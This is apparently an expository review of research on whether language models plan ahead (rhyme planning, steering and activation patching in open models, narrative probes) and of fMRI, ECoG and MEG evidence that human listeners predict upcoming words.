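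Their circuits suggest a different method from Claude's. The model begins the second line with little preparation. A few tokens before the line ends, features that signal an approaching line end direct attention back to the end of the first line, where other features represent its final sound. Attention copies that sound forward, and the model picks a word that fits. In the couplet "Fury burns where calm once stayed, / Hope flickers where the shadows laid", the model retrieves the sound "-ayed" partway through the second line and uses it for "laid". When the researchers boosted the line-end features early in the second line, the models rhymed about two words too soon.

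If a model plans a couplet's rhyme in advance, the plan is most likely to be in its features for the sound that ends the first line. Hanna and Ameisen suppressed those features and boosted the ones for a sound from another couplet. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models then switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning.

To test for backward planning, they removed the last word from both the line the model wrote during this intervention and the line it had written originally. They then had the model finish each line while still pushing it towards the new rhyme. If the model had prepared for the new rhyme while writing the altered line, it should have produced that rhyme more often when finishing that line. But it produced the new rhyme equally often from either line. In the larger models, the intervention changed the words in the middle of the line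 more than random sampling would, but these changes didn't make the new rhyme more likely.

Some circuits contained something closer to Claude's plan for "rabbit". In a few couplets, a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen boosted such features while the models continued simple children's stories. They then checked whether the output contained the feature's word, made sense, and had adapted the preceding words to fit it, as in "had a recurring dream". Larger models met all three requirements more often, but even the 14-billion-parameter model did so in only about 10% of cases. These features seem to prepare short phrases, and they occurred in a small minority of couplets.

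### Steering the rhyme in 23 open models

A simpler intervention gave a more generous answer. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families without training any transcoders. For each of ten rhyme families, such as words ending in "-ight", they collected 85 first lines and averaged the hidden states at a particular token. The difference between two averages is a steering vector:

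$$s_{1\to 2} = m\,(\bar{h}_{2} - \bar{h}_{1}).$$

Here $\bar{h}_1$ and $\bar{h}_2$ are the average states for the two rhyme families, and $m$ is the steering strength, which they set to 1.5. They added the vector to the state at one token of a new first line and let the model write the second line. Steering Gemma-2-9B from "-ing" to "-ight" changed "Soaring above where true joy will sing" into "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

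Steering at the last word of the first line worked in every model, and in nearly all of them the new rhyme appeared about as often as the model normally rhymed. To measure backward planning, Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word with no steering and no sign that it was completing a poem. For instance, the model should complete "And stood for years, enduring every" with "trick" if it had chosen the earlier words to lead to that rhyme. The models filled in a word from the right rhyme family more often than chance, and about as often for steered lines as for unsteered ones.

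Maar and colleagues also ran a version of the article test. At the end of a question, they steered each model from one noun towards another, such as from "eye" to "heart". In all 23 models, the answers then contained "an" less often and "a" more often. The researchers conclude that implicit planning is universal and starts at about a billion parameters, though it is weaker in small models.

This seems to conflict with Hanna and Ameisen, who found that small Qwen-3 models never chose "an" and that even the 14-billion-parameter one barely prepared its rhymes. Differences between the tests may explain part of the conflict. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering towards the new rhyme while the model chose the last word, which could hide a modest difference between two lines. Maar and colleagues did not steer at that point, so their test can detect weaker preparation, but it can also detect things other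 than preparation. A first line about darkness will tend to produce a second line about darkness, and words like "night" and "light" fit the end of such a line whether or not the model had planned a rhyme. The steering vectors may also carry some of that subject matter, since they are averages over lines that end in a small set of words.

The steering results have another weakness as evidence of forward planning. Steering at the last word changes the model's representation of a word already in the text. Replacing "sick" with "pain" in the prompt would also change the rhyme in any model that can rhyme, but that would not be evidence of a plan. The model could still compute the rhyme only at the end of the second line, using the altered word.

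### Encoding a rhyme and using it

Ma and Rui separate these possibilities by comparing the rhyme word with the line break after it. If the state at the line break encodes the rhyme, the model has at least moved that information away from the word. They call a representation planning-compatible if a probe can recover the coming rhyme from it much better than from other positions, and they call a position a causally active planning site if replacing the state there changes the rhyme that the model writes.

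Ma and Rui's probes could read the rhyme at the line break more clearly in the larger models of all three families. To test whether the models use this information, they ran each model on pairs of first lines that differ in their last word, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line ending in "fear". They copied the state at one token from the "fear" run into the "fright" run (activation patching) and counted how often the second line rhymed with "fear". One patched run produced "and hoped that someone would appear".

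The table gives the percentage of second lines that ended with the other rhyme when the researchers replaced one token's states at every layer.

| Model | Replacing the rhyme word's states | Replacing the line break's states |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1 | 7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 63 | 7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 76 | 1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85 | 67 |
| Llama-3-8B | 79 | 0 |
| Llama-3-70B | 75 | 2 |

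Only Gemma-3-27B used the information at the line break. The other models still relied on the rhyme word while writing the second line, consistent with the Qwen-3 circuits. Replacing a state with zeros, or with one from an unrelated sentence about the weather, almost never produced the other rhyme, so the effect depended on the particular word.

In Gemma-3-27B, replacing the rhyme word's state in early layers changed the rhyme, but this stopped working around layer 30. Replacing the line break's state began to work at about the same depth, and its success rate reached 63% at layer 33. Ma and Rui call this a handoff. They traced it to five attention heads, parallel units in an attention layer that each read from tokens separately. Replacing the output of any one of these heads had no effect, nor did replacing the three that attended most strongly to the rhyme word. Replacing all five changed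 the rhyme in 46% of cases. A stricter test, which isolated the path from the rhyme word through these heads to the line break, changed it in 57%, about 90% of the rate from replacing the whole state.

Maar and colleagues found much the same result by steering. Most of their models responded only to steering at the rhyme word, while Gemma-3-27B and the smaller Gemma-2-9B also responded strongly to steering at the line break. In Gemma-2-9B, they found two attention heads that attend to the rhyme word and the line break throughout the second line. Copying the steered output of those two heads reproduced 59 to 93% of the effect in four couplets.

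Ma and Rui used only five pairs of first lines, and the success rate in Gemma-3-27B varied from 40 to 90% between pairs. They also note that the state at the line break might influence the text only when researchers insert one from another prompt. Their test measures the rhyme at the end, not whether the earlier words lead up to it, so it cannot establish backward planning.

These open models mostly move or look up a sound, which comes from a word already in the text. Claude's "rabbit" feature instead represents a particular word that appears nowhere in the prompt. A state that holds the sound of "fright" restricts how the next line can end, but it doesn't yet determine that the last word will be "night". The patching results are therefore weaker evidence of planning than the Claude result, though they come from far more models, which other researchers can download and test.

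### Events in longer stories

Couplets are a special case because the rhyme fixes the place and sound of a later word. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied less constrained writing by having four newer models (OLMo-3.1-32B, Qwen3.5-27B, Gemma-4-31B and Mistral-Small-3.2-24B) write 500 stories each. Another language model marked 23,355 main events in the stories and labelled whether each one changed a character's inner state, the relations between characters, or the world around them. Three people checked the labels on 30 stories and mostly agreed with them.

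Probes at the end of each event then predicted the labels of the events still to come. They beat constant guessing for at least four events ahead in all four models. Jung and colleagues also compared the probes with predictors that see only the text so far, a comparison missing from Dong and colleagues' study of answer properties. The probes beat both main text-based predictors for the next event, but did not reliably beat both for any later event in any model. Their success further ahead may therefore reflect what any reader could guess from the story, such as that an unresolved quarrel will probably lead to another scene between the same people.

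They then took the direction in OLMo's hidden states that predicted a change in relations between characters, and added it to the states at every token as the model wrote. At one strength, adding the direction raised the share of such events by 17 percentage points, and subtracting it lowered the share by 24. At twice that strength the changes were larger, but the stories got worse, and 7 of the 100 stories written with the direction added contained no main events. In Gemma-4, whose probes scored highest, both adding and subtracting the direction reduced the share of such events at high strengths and often made the text break down.

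Jung and colleagues applied the push at every token, so it could just have made OLMo write more about relationships at each step. They don't claim to have found planning. The contrast with Gemma-4 also matches Ma and Rui's result in another setting, since the model with the most readable information was not the one whose output the researchers could control.

### Model size and task

Larger models do better in every study that varied size, but planning doesn't start at the same size in every model. Qwen-3 begins to choose "an" correctly between 4 and 8 billion parameters. Claude prepares whole lines, but Anthropic hasn't published its size. Llama-3-70B doesn't use the line break, while the smaller Gemma-2-9B does, so model family matters as well as size. Ma and Rui leave open whether the architecture or the training is responsible.

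The task matters at least as much. The same 14-billion-parameter Qwen-3 reliably chooses "an" but hardly plans its rhymes. A mistake with the article shows up in the next token. The last word of a couplet is about eight tokens away, many different lines can end in an acceptable rhyme, and the model can still look up the sound when it gets there. Hanna and Ameisen found no general planning mechanism that served both tasks, and Maar and colleagues found that question answering and rhyming relied on different attention heads.

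Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn to plan backward only after they have exhausted easier ways to reduce their loss, because backward planning requires a separate skill for each kind of sentence. Next-token training also removes much of the penalty for failing to plan, because the training text supplies "an" even when the model predicted "a". The same problem arises in Bachmann and Nagarajan's path-finding task. Training a model on its own output, as in reinforcement learning, may reward planning more because the model has to continue from its mistakes.

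The evidence is mixed on whether learning from its own output makes a model plan ahead more. Maar and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models scored higher on their planning measures than the base versions. In Hanna and Ameisen's tests, the instruction-tuned Qwen-3 models were better than the base models at choosing "is" over "are", which involves arithmetic, but slightly worse at choosing "an". Instruction tuning changes many things, including how well a model rhymes and counts, so neither comparison isolates the effect of a model learning from its own output.

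## The fMRI study in which the fit peaked at eight words ahead

Editing a hidden state can show whether a model uses a word before writing it. Researchers can't edit a listener's brain this way, so they look for signs in recordings that people represent words before hearing them. Caucheteux and colleagues concluded from fMRI that the brain forecasts several words ahead, because their encoding model fitted best when they added GPT-2's states for words up to eight ahead.

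The researchers set out to test predictive coding, a general theory that the brain constantly predicts its input, compares the prediction with what arrives and uses the difference to correct itself. According to the theory, higher areas of the cortex should predict further ahead, and in more abstract terms, than areas close to the senses. Earlier studies of speech had mostly used surprisal, a measure of how unexpected a word is, and had found that brain activity varies with it. But surprisal is a single number per word and usually comes from a model that predicts only the next word, so it reveals little about what a listener expects or how far ahead. A language model's hidden states contain hundreds of numbers, and researchers can take them from any word in the story.

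The recordings come from Narratives, a public collection of fMRI data from 345 people who listened to 27 spoken stories lasting 7 to 56 minutes. Removing noisy recordings left 304 people and four hours of unique audio. Caucheteux and colleagues fitted one encoding model per voxel, using GPT-2's layer-8 states at six delays as inputs.

### The forecast window

They then gave the regression a second set of inputs, the forecast window. For word $n$ and distance $d$, the window is

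$$\tilde{X}^{(d)}_n = X_{n+d-6} \oplus X_{n+d-5} \oplus \dots \oplus X_{n+d},$$

where $X_n$ is GPT-2's state at word $n$ and $\oplus$ joins vectors end to end. The window always holds seven words, and $d$ is the position of the last one. At $d=8$ it holds words 2 to 8 after the current word. If the current word is "in", from "Madison Square Garden is located in New York City", the window holds the states at "York", "City" and the next five words, but not the state at "New". At $d=6$ it starts with the current word, and at $d=-1$ it holds only past words. (The equation printed in the article starts one word earlier, at $n+d-7$, which would make eight words. The text describes seven and lists words 2 to 8, so the equation is probably a slip.)

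Seven states of 768 numbers make 5,376. The researchers compressed the window to the same size as the compressed features of the current word, so that a longer window would not get more inputs. The forecast score is the gain in brain score $\mathcal{R}$ from adding the window:

$$\mathcal{F}^{(d)} = \mathcal{R}\big(X \oplus \tilde{X}^{(d)}\big) - \mathcal{R}(X).$$

They computed it for distances from 10 words back to 30 words ahead. The forecast distance is the one with the highest score:

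$$d^* = \arg\max_{d \in [-10,\,30]} \mathcal{F}^{(d)}.$$

A flat curve would mean that adding later words does not improve the match between GPT-2's states and the brain. Caucheteux and colleagues planned to take a peak beyond the next word as a sign that the brain makes forecasts that GPT-2 does not.

The window contains no predictions by GPT-2, only the states that it computed after reading the words the speaker actually said.

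### A gain of 23%

The average forecast score peaked at $d=8$, where adding the window raised the brain score by 23%, with a spread of 9 points across individuals. At the stories' average speaking rate, eight words last 3.15 seconds, or about two scans.

The percentage is large partly because the starting point is low. The average correlation over all voxels includes many that hardly respond to language, and in Caucheteux and colleagues' plot it stays below 0.03 with or without the window. A 23% gain is therefore about 0.005 in correlation. On their map of the brain, the scale for significant gains runs from 0.004 to 0.020, while the scale for brain scores goes up to 0.23. With 304 listeners, even small differences can be statistically reliable, so noise is unlikely to explain the gain, but its cause is hard to work out.

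The fit peaked at $d=8$, but eight marks the far edge of a seven-word window whose middle is the fifth word ahead. The windows at $d=7$ and $d=9$ each share six of those seven words, so moving the window by one word barely changes the summed vectors, as a reviewer of the preprint pointed out in *Open reviews* (2022). The reviewer found the methods solid and the results convincing, but asked whether this similarity explained the small scores, since eight words correspond to only one or two scans.

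The preprint, *Long-range and hierarchical language predictions in brains and algorithms* (Caucheteux, Gramfort and King, 2021), also reports a version of the test in which the window grows instead of sliding, so that at distance $d$ it holds all of the next $d$ words. The score in this version peaked at 7.9 words on average, plus or minus 0.5. This supports the eight-word result, although both versions have the same timing limits. The published article adds that every word from zero to ten ahead contributed significantly to the effect, which suggests a broad range of useful words rather than a special role for the eighth.

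### Differences between areas, and between grammar and meaning

Predictive coding implies that higher areas look further ahead, so the researchers also found $d^*$ separately for each voxel and person. It was larger in frontal areas than in temporal ones. In the inferior frontal gyrus, which includes Broca's area, it was 0.9 words larger than in the anterior superior temporal sulcus.

At the stories' average rate, 0.9 words is about 0.35 seconds, a quarter of the time between two scans. Averaging over hundreds of people can reveal a shift that small, but the speed of the blood response varies somewhat across the brain, and systematic differences between areas could also produce one. The six delays should account for much of these differences. The researchers also mapped $d^*$ only in voxels where the score at $d=8$ was significantly higher than at $d=0$. This avoids looking for a peak in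 a flat curve, but it favours voxels that peak near eight.

Caucheteux and colleagues then fixed the distance at eight words and varied the GPT-2 layer that supplied the states. The best layer was deeper for association areas, which combine information from several senses, than for areas that process sound. For the angular gyrus, in the parietal lobe, it was 2.5 layers deeper than for Heschl's gyrus, where sound signals first reach the cortex. The researchers conclude that higher areas make more abstract predictions. The reviewer doubted that deeper layers are always more abstract, since GPT-2's last layers specialise in predicting the next word.

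The researchers also split each GPT-2 state into what they call a syntactic part and a semantic part. For each context, they generated ten continuations with the same grammar as the true one but randomly chosen words. After "Great, your paper", for instance, these include "remains so true" and "appears so small". The syntactic part is the average of GPT-2's states over the ten continuations, which keeps the grammar they share. The semantic part is the true state minus this average.

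Windows built from the semantic part scored highest at $d=8$ and helped most in the frontal and parietal lobes. Windows built from the syntactic part scored highest at $d=5$ and helped mainly in superior temporal and left frontal areas. The two distances differ by 1.2 seconds, again less than the duration of one scan. The semantic part is also just what remains after the syntactic part is removed, so it contains whatever GPT-2 encodes besides grammar, including the exact choice of words. The syntactic score fell below zero for distant windows, which can happen when added inputs carry no useful information and the regression uses them to fit noise.

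### The controls

Adding any extra inputs might raise the score. To test this, Caucheteux and colleagues built windows from words picked at random from all the stories, and the gain disappeared. The sliding analysis also included windows of the same size that held only past words, and the average score was lower for all of them than at its peak, eight words ahead.

They also built windows from words that GPT-2 generated instead of the words the speaker said. At each point, GPT-2 continued the story so far, either by always choosing the most probable next word or by sampling at random. These windows also improved the brain score, but less than windows built from the true words.

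The result of this control can be explained in two ways. A listener may make guesses like GPT-2's, so that the states at the guessed words resemble something in the listener's head. But a continuation depends only on the text so far, so its states also represent the earlier words, in a different way. Perhaps they match the brain signal better than the state at the current word does, whether or not the listener predicts anything. Caucheteux and colleagues introduce the control to ask how much of the gain comes from information about later words and how much from a different representation of earlier ones. The result shows that a gain is possible without any information about the words actually to come, but it doesn't show that the listener is guessing.

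The true words worked better, and the researchers take this as a sign that GPT-2 predicts imperfectly. People may well predict stories better than GPT-2 did. Alternatively, the brain signal may contain responses to the true words themselves, which listeners had heard by the time of many of the relevant scans.

In the preprint, Caucheteux and colleagues repeated the analysis with eight models, including XLNet, Transformer-XL and several sizes of GPT-2, and found a gain from words about eight ahead in all of them. In the published version, they also ran the main analyses without compressing the features. The forecast effect was slightly larger, so the compression didn't create it.

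### What the gain implies about GPT-2

The positive forecast score points to something that GPT-2's state at "in" lacks as a model of the brain signal, and is not evidence that GPT-2 encodes words eight ahead. The regression includes that state both with and without the window. If the state already contained everything about the next eight words that is relevant to the brain signal, in a form that a linear regression could use, adding the window would not improve the fit. Caucheteux and colleagues interpret the result the same way, contrasting a brain that forecasts over long distances with models that mostly predict nearby words.

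The forecast score does not settle whether GPT-2 encodes later words, so even saying that GPT-2 "lacks" this information is too strong. The regression is linear and uses the states of one layer, compressed from 768 numbers to a few components. GPT-2's state at "in" could contain a trace of "York" that is lost in the compression or that only GPT-2's later layers could use, as Pal and colleagues suggest for GPT-J. The peak at eight words is also unrelated to offset 8, where Ma and Rui's probes failed, because that offset is a distance in tokens and concerns what a model's states contain about its own output.

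### A timeline of scans and delays

Even the conclusion about the brain depends on timing. The blood response is slow, so the encoding model includes words from several delays, and many of the "future" words in the window are already among them. The following timeline is reconstructed from the settings that Caucheteux and colleagues report, but they do not present it. It treats the six delays as consecutive 1.5-second stretches that cover the nine seconds before a scan. It also assumes a steady 2.54 words per second, so words 2 to 8 ahead come 0.8 to 3.1 seconds later.

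| When the listener heard the "current" words | When words 2 to 8 ahead came | Does the model without a window already include them? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 to 7.5 s before the scan | 8.2 to 4.4 s before | Yes, all |
| 7.5 to 6 s before | 6.7 to 2.9 s before | Yes, all |
| 6 to 4.5 s before | 5.2 to 1.4 s before | Yes, all |
| 4.5 to 3 s before | 3.7 s before to 0.1 s after | Nearly all |
| 3 to 1.5 s before | 2.2 s before to 1.6 s after | About half |
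| 1.5 to 0 s before | 0.7 s before to 3.1 s after | Very few |

Suppose the blood response peaks five seconds after the brain activity that causes it, so a scan mainly reflects brain activity from five seconds earlier. If the listener was anticipating the eighth word ahead at that moment, that word arrived 3.1 seconds later, or 1.9 seconds before the scan. The ordinary encoding model's inputs already include GPT-2's state at that word, in the stretch from 3 to 1.5 seconds before the scan. The regression could use that state to fit the anticipation without a forecast window.

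The window does add some words that the ordinary model doesn't have, the ones the speaker said after the scan. The scan could reflect anticipation of them only if it picked up brain activity from the previous three seconds or so, and the blood response to that activity has hardly begun by then. So access to later words probably doesn't produce most of the gain.

Finer timing is another possible explanation for the result. The ordinary model sums the vectors of the roughly four words in a scan, which loses their order. The window provides seven more sums, each shifted by one more word, so they cross the boundaries between scans. The regression can use these sums to distinguish words early in a scan from words late in it.

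Ridge regression may also contribute to the higher score. It penalizes large weights, and near copies of an input let it spread the same effect over several smaller weights, which lowers the penalty. With two identical copies, the penalty is halved. The window adds near copies of words that the model already includes, so the score could rise without any new information.

But a window of past words also supplies finer timing and near copies, and it helped less. A possible reason is that GPT-2's states draw only on earlier words. The state at "City" contains information about "New" and the building, and can represent the whole name, while states from before "in" contain nothing about "in". Later states may describe the current words better than the current state simply because they have more context. If the listener's brain keeps working out the meaning of a phrase after it ends, later states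 should fit that activity well.

Real anticipation would also favour later words, and the fMRI analysis can't distinguish the two explanations. Separating them is even harder because neighbouring words in any text are statistically related, so the model's states at later words help a regression reconstruct brain responses to earlier ones.

However, the reviewer who asked about the freedom to weight the six delays supposed that it should only reduce the measured effect, and the timeline supports that. If the ordinary model can already use later words through its shorter delays, it should already fit part of any real anticipation, and the forecast score then understates that anticipation. The 23% gain comes on top of whatever the delays contribute, so it doesn't count their contribution twice, but it is poor evidence about when the brain represented the words.

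### Training GPT-2 to look eight words ahead

In one experiment, Caucheteux and colleagues trained GPT-2 further on Wikipedia instead of giving the regression the true later words as extra inputs. They trained it both to predict the next word and to predict the layer-8 state that a fixed copy of the original model would compute eight words later. The second objective rewarded predictions that were closer to that state than to 2,000 states from other places. They trained only the upper layers, 8 to 12, and made seven versions that weighted the two objectives differently.

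They then computed brain scores for each version without a forecast window. When the two objectives had equal weight, scores in the inferior frontal gyrus and in the angular and supramarginal gyri were on average more than 2% higher than for a version trained further on next-word prediction alone. Scores in auditory areas did not improve significantly.

This is better evidence than the forecast window that a longer-range objective makes GPT-2's states more like activity in these areas, because both versions had the same words to work with. But the gain is tiny, a few per cent on a small brain score. The comparison also leaves out the original GPT-2. In a separate attempt, training the whole network further on next-word prediction significantly lowered brain scores. The gain may therefore partly reflect the long-range objective limiting such a drop, rather than improving on the original model.

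A better fit could also come from tracking the topic rather than from forecasting. The words eight ahead are mostly unpredictable, but they are usually about the same subject as the current words, so a model can do well on the new objective by keeping a clearer record of what the passage is about. Brain areas that combine information over long stretches of speech would match such a record whether or not they predict anything. The same ambiguity arose when Gloeckle and colleagues trained language models on several future tokens.

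### A second fMRI analysis

Yin, Ye and Li (2024), in *Language Reconstruction with Brain Predictive Coding from fMRI Data*, ran a similar test before building a system to reconstruct text from brain recordings. They also used layer 8 of GPT-2. Their prediction score has the same form as the forecast score, but they varied the length of the window as well as its distance. Their $d$ is the distance to the first word in the window, not the last.

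They tried windows of 1 to 11 words at distances from 0 to 12 on recordings of three people from a different dataset. For every window length, the score rose with distance and then fell. Windows of about four to six words scored higher than much shorter or longer ones, and scores were higher in language areas than in the whole cortex or in areas picked at random. On recordings of 230 people from Narratives, they tested only two-word windows. The score peaked at $d=4$ and fell below zero at $d=11$.

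The peaks at four and eight words differ mostly because the two analyses define distance differently. A two-word window that starts four words ahead holds words 4 and 5. The best window in the study by Caucheteux and colleagues ends eight words ahead and holds words 2 to 8, with word 5 in the middle. Both analyses therefore find the largest gain from words about two seconds after the current one.

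The agreement is weaker support than it seems, because the 230 people come from the same collection as the 304 in the original study. The gain from adding later words also has a possible simpler explanation. Yin and colleagues used only the first word of each scan as the current word. With nearly four words per scan, the next three words usually belong to the same scan, and the fourth is often the first word of the next. Including later words in the regression therefore adds speech that the baseline left out, which should improve the fit even if the listener's brain responded only to words already heard.

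The reconstruction system seems at first to offer independent evidence. Its side network learns to output upcoming words from activity in brain areas that the test had linked to prediction. Adding this network raised a word-matching score by 6 to 7 points out of 100 for each of the three people. The side network gave poor results when it used randomly picked areas. On Narratives, the benefit was again greatest at a distance of about four words.

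But Yin and colleagues combine each scan with several later ones before passing it to either network, because the blood response is slow. The side network therefore receives scans taken after the listener heard the "upcoming" words. Its success shows that those scans contain useful information about the words, as we would expect if the scans include the brain's response to hearing them.

### Time scales in the past

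Predictions can also differ in time scale by how much of the preceding text they draw on. Schmitt, Erb and colleagues (2021) studied this in *Predicting speech from a cortical hierarchy of event-based time scales*. They scanned 34 people who listened to a one-hour German story over a stream of background sounds. They also trained two five-layer LSTMs, an older type of language model than the transformer, to predict the next word.

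One model updated all its layers at every word. In the second, a layer passed information upwards only at the end of what the model treated as an event. For example, the sentence "The wild wine was called ink grapes" is a small event in the story. It is part of a larger event, the narrator's walk to her parents' house, which is part of her visit to her home town. The higher layers of the second model changed rarely and held information about long stretches of the story.

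The researchers computed the surprisal of more than 9,000 words from each layer separately, which gave five versions based on shorter or longer context. They then found where in the temporal and parietal lobes brain activity followed each version most closely. For the model with events, surprisal based on longer context peaked further up, towards the parietal lobe, moving about 12 millimetres per layer in the left hemisphere. The peaks for the model that updated at every word had no such order.

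This agrees with Caucheteux and colleagues that areas further from the auditory cortex work with longer stretches of language. But it is not evidence that those areas represent words further ahead, because every surprisal value concerns only the next word and relates to the response after that word has arrived. Schmitt and colleagues also tried entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is before the word arrives, so it is closer to a listener's expectation. Entropy showed no order along the cortex.

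One result fits predictive coding more specifically. In the left hemisphere, neighbouring areas in the sequence were more strongly coupled when surprisal was high, as the theory implies if prediction errors travel up and corrected predictions travel down. The right hemisphere did not show this pattern. The event model also didn't predict brain activity significantly better than the simpler model in any area, and the simpler model did better in early auditory cortex and the supramarginal gyrus.

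### Larger models

GPT-2 dates from 2019, and a forecast window might add less to a better language model. *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI* (2023) reports that larger models, such as those of the OPT and LLaMA families, predict fMRI responses up to 15% better than smaller ones, through a better representation of the text and without a forecast window. That figure comes from other data and can't be subtracted from the 23%, but it shows that GPT-2 is a weak baseline. Some of the window's benefit may come from information about the story so far that a better model would already have in its current state.

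The preprint's tests on other models count against a simple version of this argument, because the gain at about eight words appeared in every size of GPT-2 tested, but those models are all several generations old. *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path* (2025) compares newer models, including Llama-3-8B, with brain responses to about 270,000 words. However, it examines when each layer's match with the brain peaks and does not add upcoming words to the regression.

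Repeating the forecast-window analysis on Narratives with a current model would show how much of the gain depends on GPT-2's weaknesses. It would not solve the timing problem, which requires faster recordings such as MEG and ECoG. In those data, adding upcoming words improved the fit only after the listeners had heard those words.

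## Faster recordings around the start of each word

Unlike fMRI, MEG and ECoG can separate the brain's response to a word from the activity just before it. A new word started about every 0.4 seconds in the fMRI stories, and MEG and ECoG take hundreds of measurements in that time. Researchers can line up the recording with the start of each word and check whether activity before that point contains information about the word.

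Slow scans keep some information about fast events. *Fine-tuning language encoding models on slow fMRI improves prediction for fast ECoG* (2026) reports that language models fine-tuned on fMRI responses sampled once every four seconds became better at predicting ECoG signals. But this kind of result can't show whether the information was in the brain before or after the listener heard the word.

Pre-onset encoding means that a regression on a word's vector can predict brain activity recorded before the word begins. Pre-activation means that the listener's brain represents the word before the listener hears it. Several groups have found pre-onset encoding, but they disagree about whether it is evidence of pre-activation.

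### Nine patients and a podcast

The best-known evidence comes from Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022), in *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*. They recorded ECoG from nine epilepsy patients whose only task was to listen to a half-hour podcast, the same one used in the public dataset that Zada and colleagues later released.

To measure how predictable the story was, the researchers had other people read the transcript through a moving window of ten words and guess each next word, collecting 50 guesses per word. The guesses were right 28% of the time, compared with 6% for always guessing "the". GPT-2's probabilities had a correlation of 0.79 with how often people guessed each word, so the researchers used GPT-2 as a stand-in for the listener's expectations.

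They then fitted an encoding model for each electrode at each of 161 moments, from two seconds before a word's start to two seconds after it:

$$\hat{y}_n(\tau) = w_\tau \cdot x_n + b_\tau.$$

Here $x_n$ is the vector for word $n$, $\tau$ is the time relative to the start of that word, and $\hat{y}_n(\tau)$ is the predicted strength of fast electrical activity, between 70 and 200 cycles per second. The weights $w_\tau$ differ at each moment, so each moment has its own brain score.

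The first vectors came from GloVe, a method that gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context. In 160 electrodes that responded to words, the average score peaked 150 to 200 milliseconds after a word began, but it was already above chance 800 milliseconds before the word began. The researchers averaged the signal over 200 milliseconds and filtered it, so only scores from the last 200 milliseconds before a word may include some response to the word itself. The podcast has nearly three words per second, so 800 milliseconds is a little over two words, compared with eight in the fMRI study.

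Vectors from GPT-2 gave higher scores and fit activity from longer before each word. The article reports an improvement up to four seconds before a word, but the moments described in its methods section begin at two seconds, which is the figure later papers usually quote. The earlier fit is weak evidence of anticipation, because Goldstein and colleagues represented each word by GPT-2's state at the previous word, from which the model predicts the next one. The vector for "York" was therefore GPT-2's state at "New". That state contains a prediction of "York", but it also summarizes everything the listener has heard so far, so it should fit activity from earlier seconds even if the listener anticipates nothing.

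GloVe vectors don't have this problem, but neighbouring words are related, so the vector for "York" might predict the brain's response to "New". To test this, the researchers replaced GloVe with a random vector for each distinct word, so that related words no longer had similar vectors, and dropped word pairs that occurred more than once. They also found that a regression on the previous and current words' vectors did better before the current word began than a regression on the previous word's vector alone. Pre-onset encoding remained after all of these controls, but they deal only with adjacent words. In "Madison Square Garden is located in New York", "York" is also linked to "Garden", which the listener may still be processing.

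### Wrong guesses

A more direct test used the 38% of words that were not among GPT-2's five most probable. After "our story begins deep in the", for example, GPT-2's top guess was "ocean", but the speaker said "rainforest". If listeners predict the same words as GPT-2, brain activity before the word should fit the vector for "ocean", and activity after it should fit "rainforest". Goldstein and colleagues found this pattern across the wrongly predicted words, and a similar one when they used people's guesses instead of GPT-2's. They consider this unequivocal evidence that prediction before a word is separate from comprehension after it.

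The result is suggestive, but it has another possible explanation. GPT-2 chose "ocean" because of the words before it, so the vector for "ocean" has more in common with "deep" than the vector for an unexpected word does. A regression on the vector for "ocean" could therefore be predicting the brain's response to "deep", which the listener had just heard. The fMRI control with words generated by GPT-2 had the same weakness.

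The researchers also did the reverse analysis, training a neural network to identify words from brain activity. They measured its performance as the area under a curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect identification. With GPT-2 vectors, the AUC was above chance from about one second before a word began and peaked at 0.74 shortly after it began. This again shows that information about a word is available before it begins, but a decoder can use links between words just as an encoding model can.

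Brain activity before a word was stronger when GPT-2 was more certain about what came next. About 400 milliseconds after the word began, activity was stronger when the word was more surprising. The first effect fits anticipation, but very predictable words also tend to follow particular kinds of words or phrases, and the activity might be a response to those instead.

*Prediction, syntax and semantic grounding in the brain and large language models* combined MEG with electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltages from the scalp, in 29 people listening to a German audiobook. The paper reports activity before the start of nouns and interprets it as anticipation. This interpretation has a similar difficulty, because German nouns often follow an article or an adjective, and some of that activity may be a response to the earlier word.

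### The same effect in MEG

Nine patients and half an hour of speech are a small sample, but pre-onset encoding has also been found in much longer recordings. In *A 10-hour within-participant magnetoencephalography narrative dataset to test models of language comprehension*, Armeni, Güçlü and colleagues (2022) recorded MEG from three people who each listened to ten hours of Sherlock Holmes stories, wearing custom head casts to keep them still.

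Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding*, found pre-onset encoding in all three listeners, whether they used GPT-2, GloVe or random vectors. Before word onset, encoding scores were 17 to 46% higher for words that GPT-2 had predicted correctly than for other words, depending on the listener. In a second dataset, with 27 people and computer-generated speech, they found pre-onset encoding again but no advantage for predictable words.

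*Reassessing prediction in the brain* (Azizpour and colleagues, 2026) used the same three MEG listeners and the podcast ECoG data. Its inputs were GPT-2's layer-8 states at each word, not at the word before. It also kept the words for fitting and testing apart in time, whereas Goldstein and colleagues split words at random, so neighbouring words could end up on both sides of the split. In both kinds of recording, the score was still above zero up to one second before a word.

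They then removed from each vector everything a linear regression could predict from the previous eight words, about two seconds of speech. Pre-onset encoding barely changed. It was slightly weaker but still present when they kept only the first occurrence of each pair of adjacent words, which cut the ten hours of MEG to two and a half. This is a stronger control than removing one neighbour, although the regression may still use links between words that are present in the brain signal.

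### Does the brain use the same code before and after a word?

If listeners pre-activate "York", their brains might briefly enter the state that hearing "York" would produce. An ordinary encoding model can't test this because it has separate weights for each moment, and the weights that predict brain activity half a second before a word may be completely different from those that predict it afterward.

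Azizpour and colleagues therefore used temporal generalisation, in which researchers fit the weights at one moment $s$ and test them at another moment $t$:

$$R(s,t) = \text{corr}_n\big(w_s \cdot x_n + b_s,\; y_n(t)\big).$$

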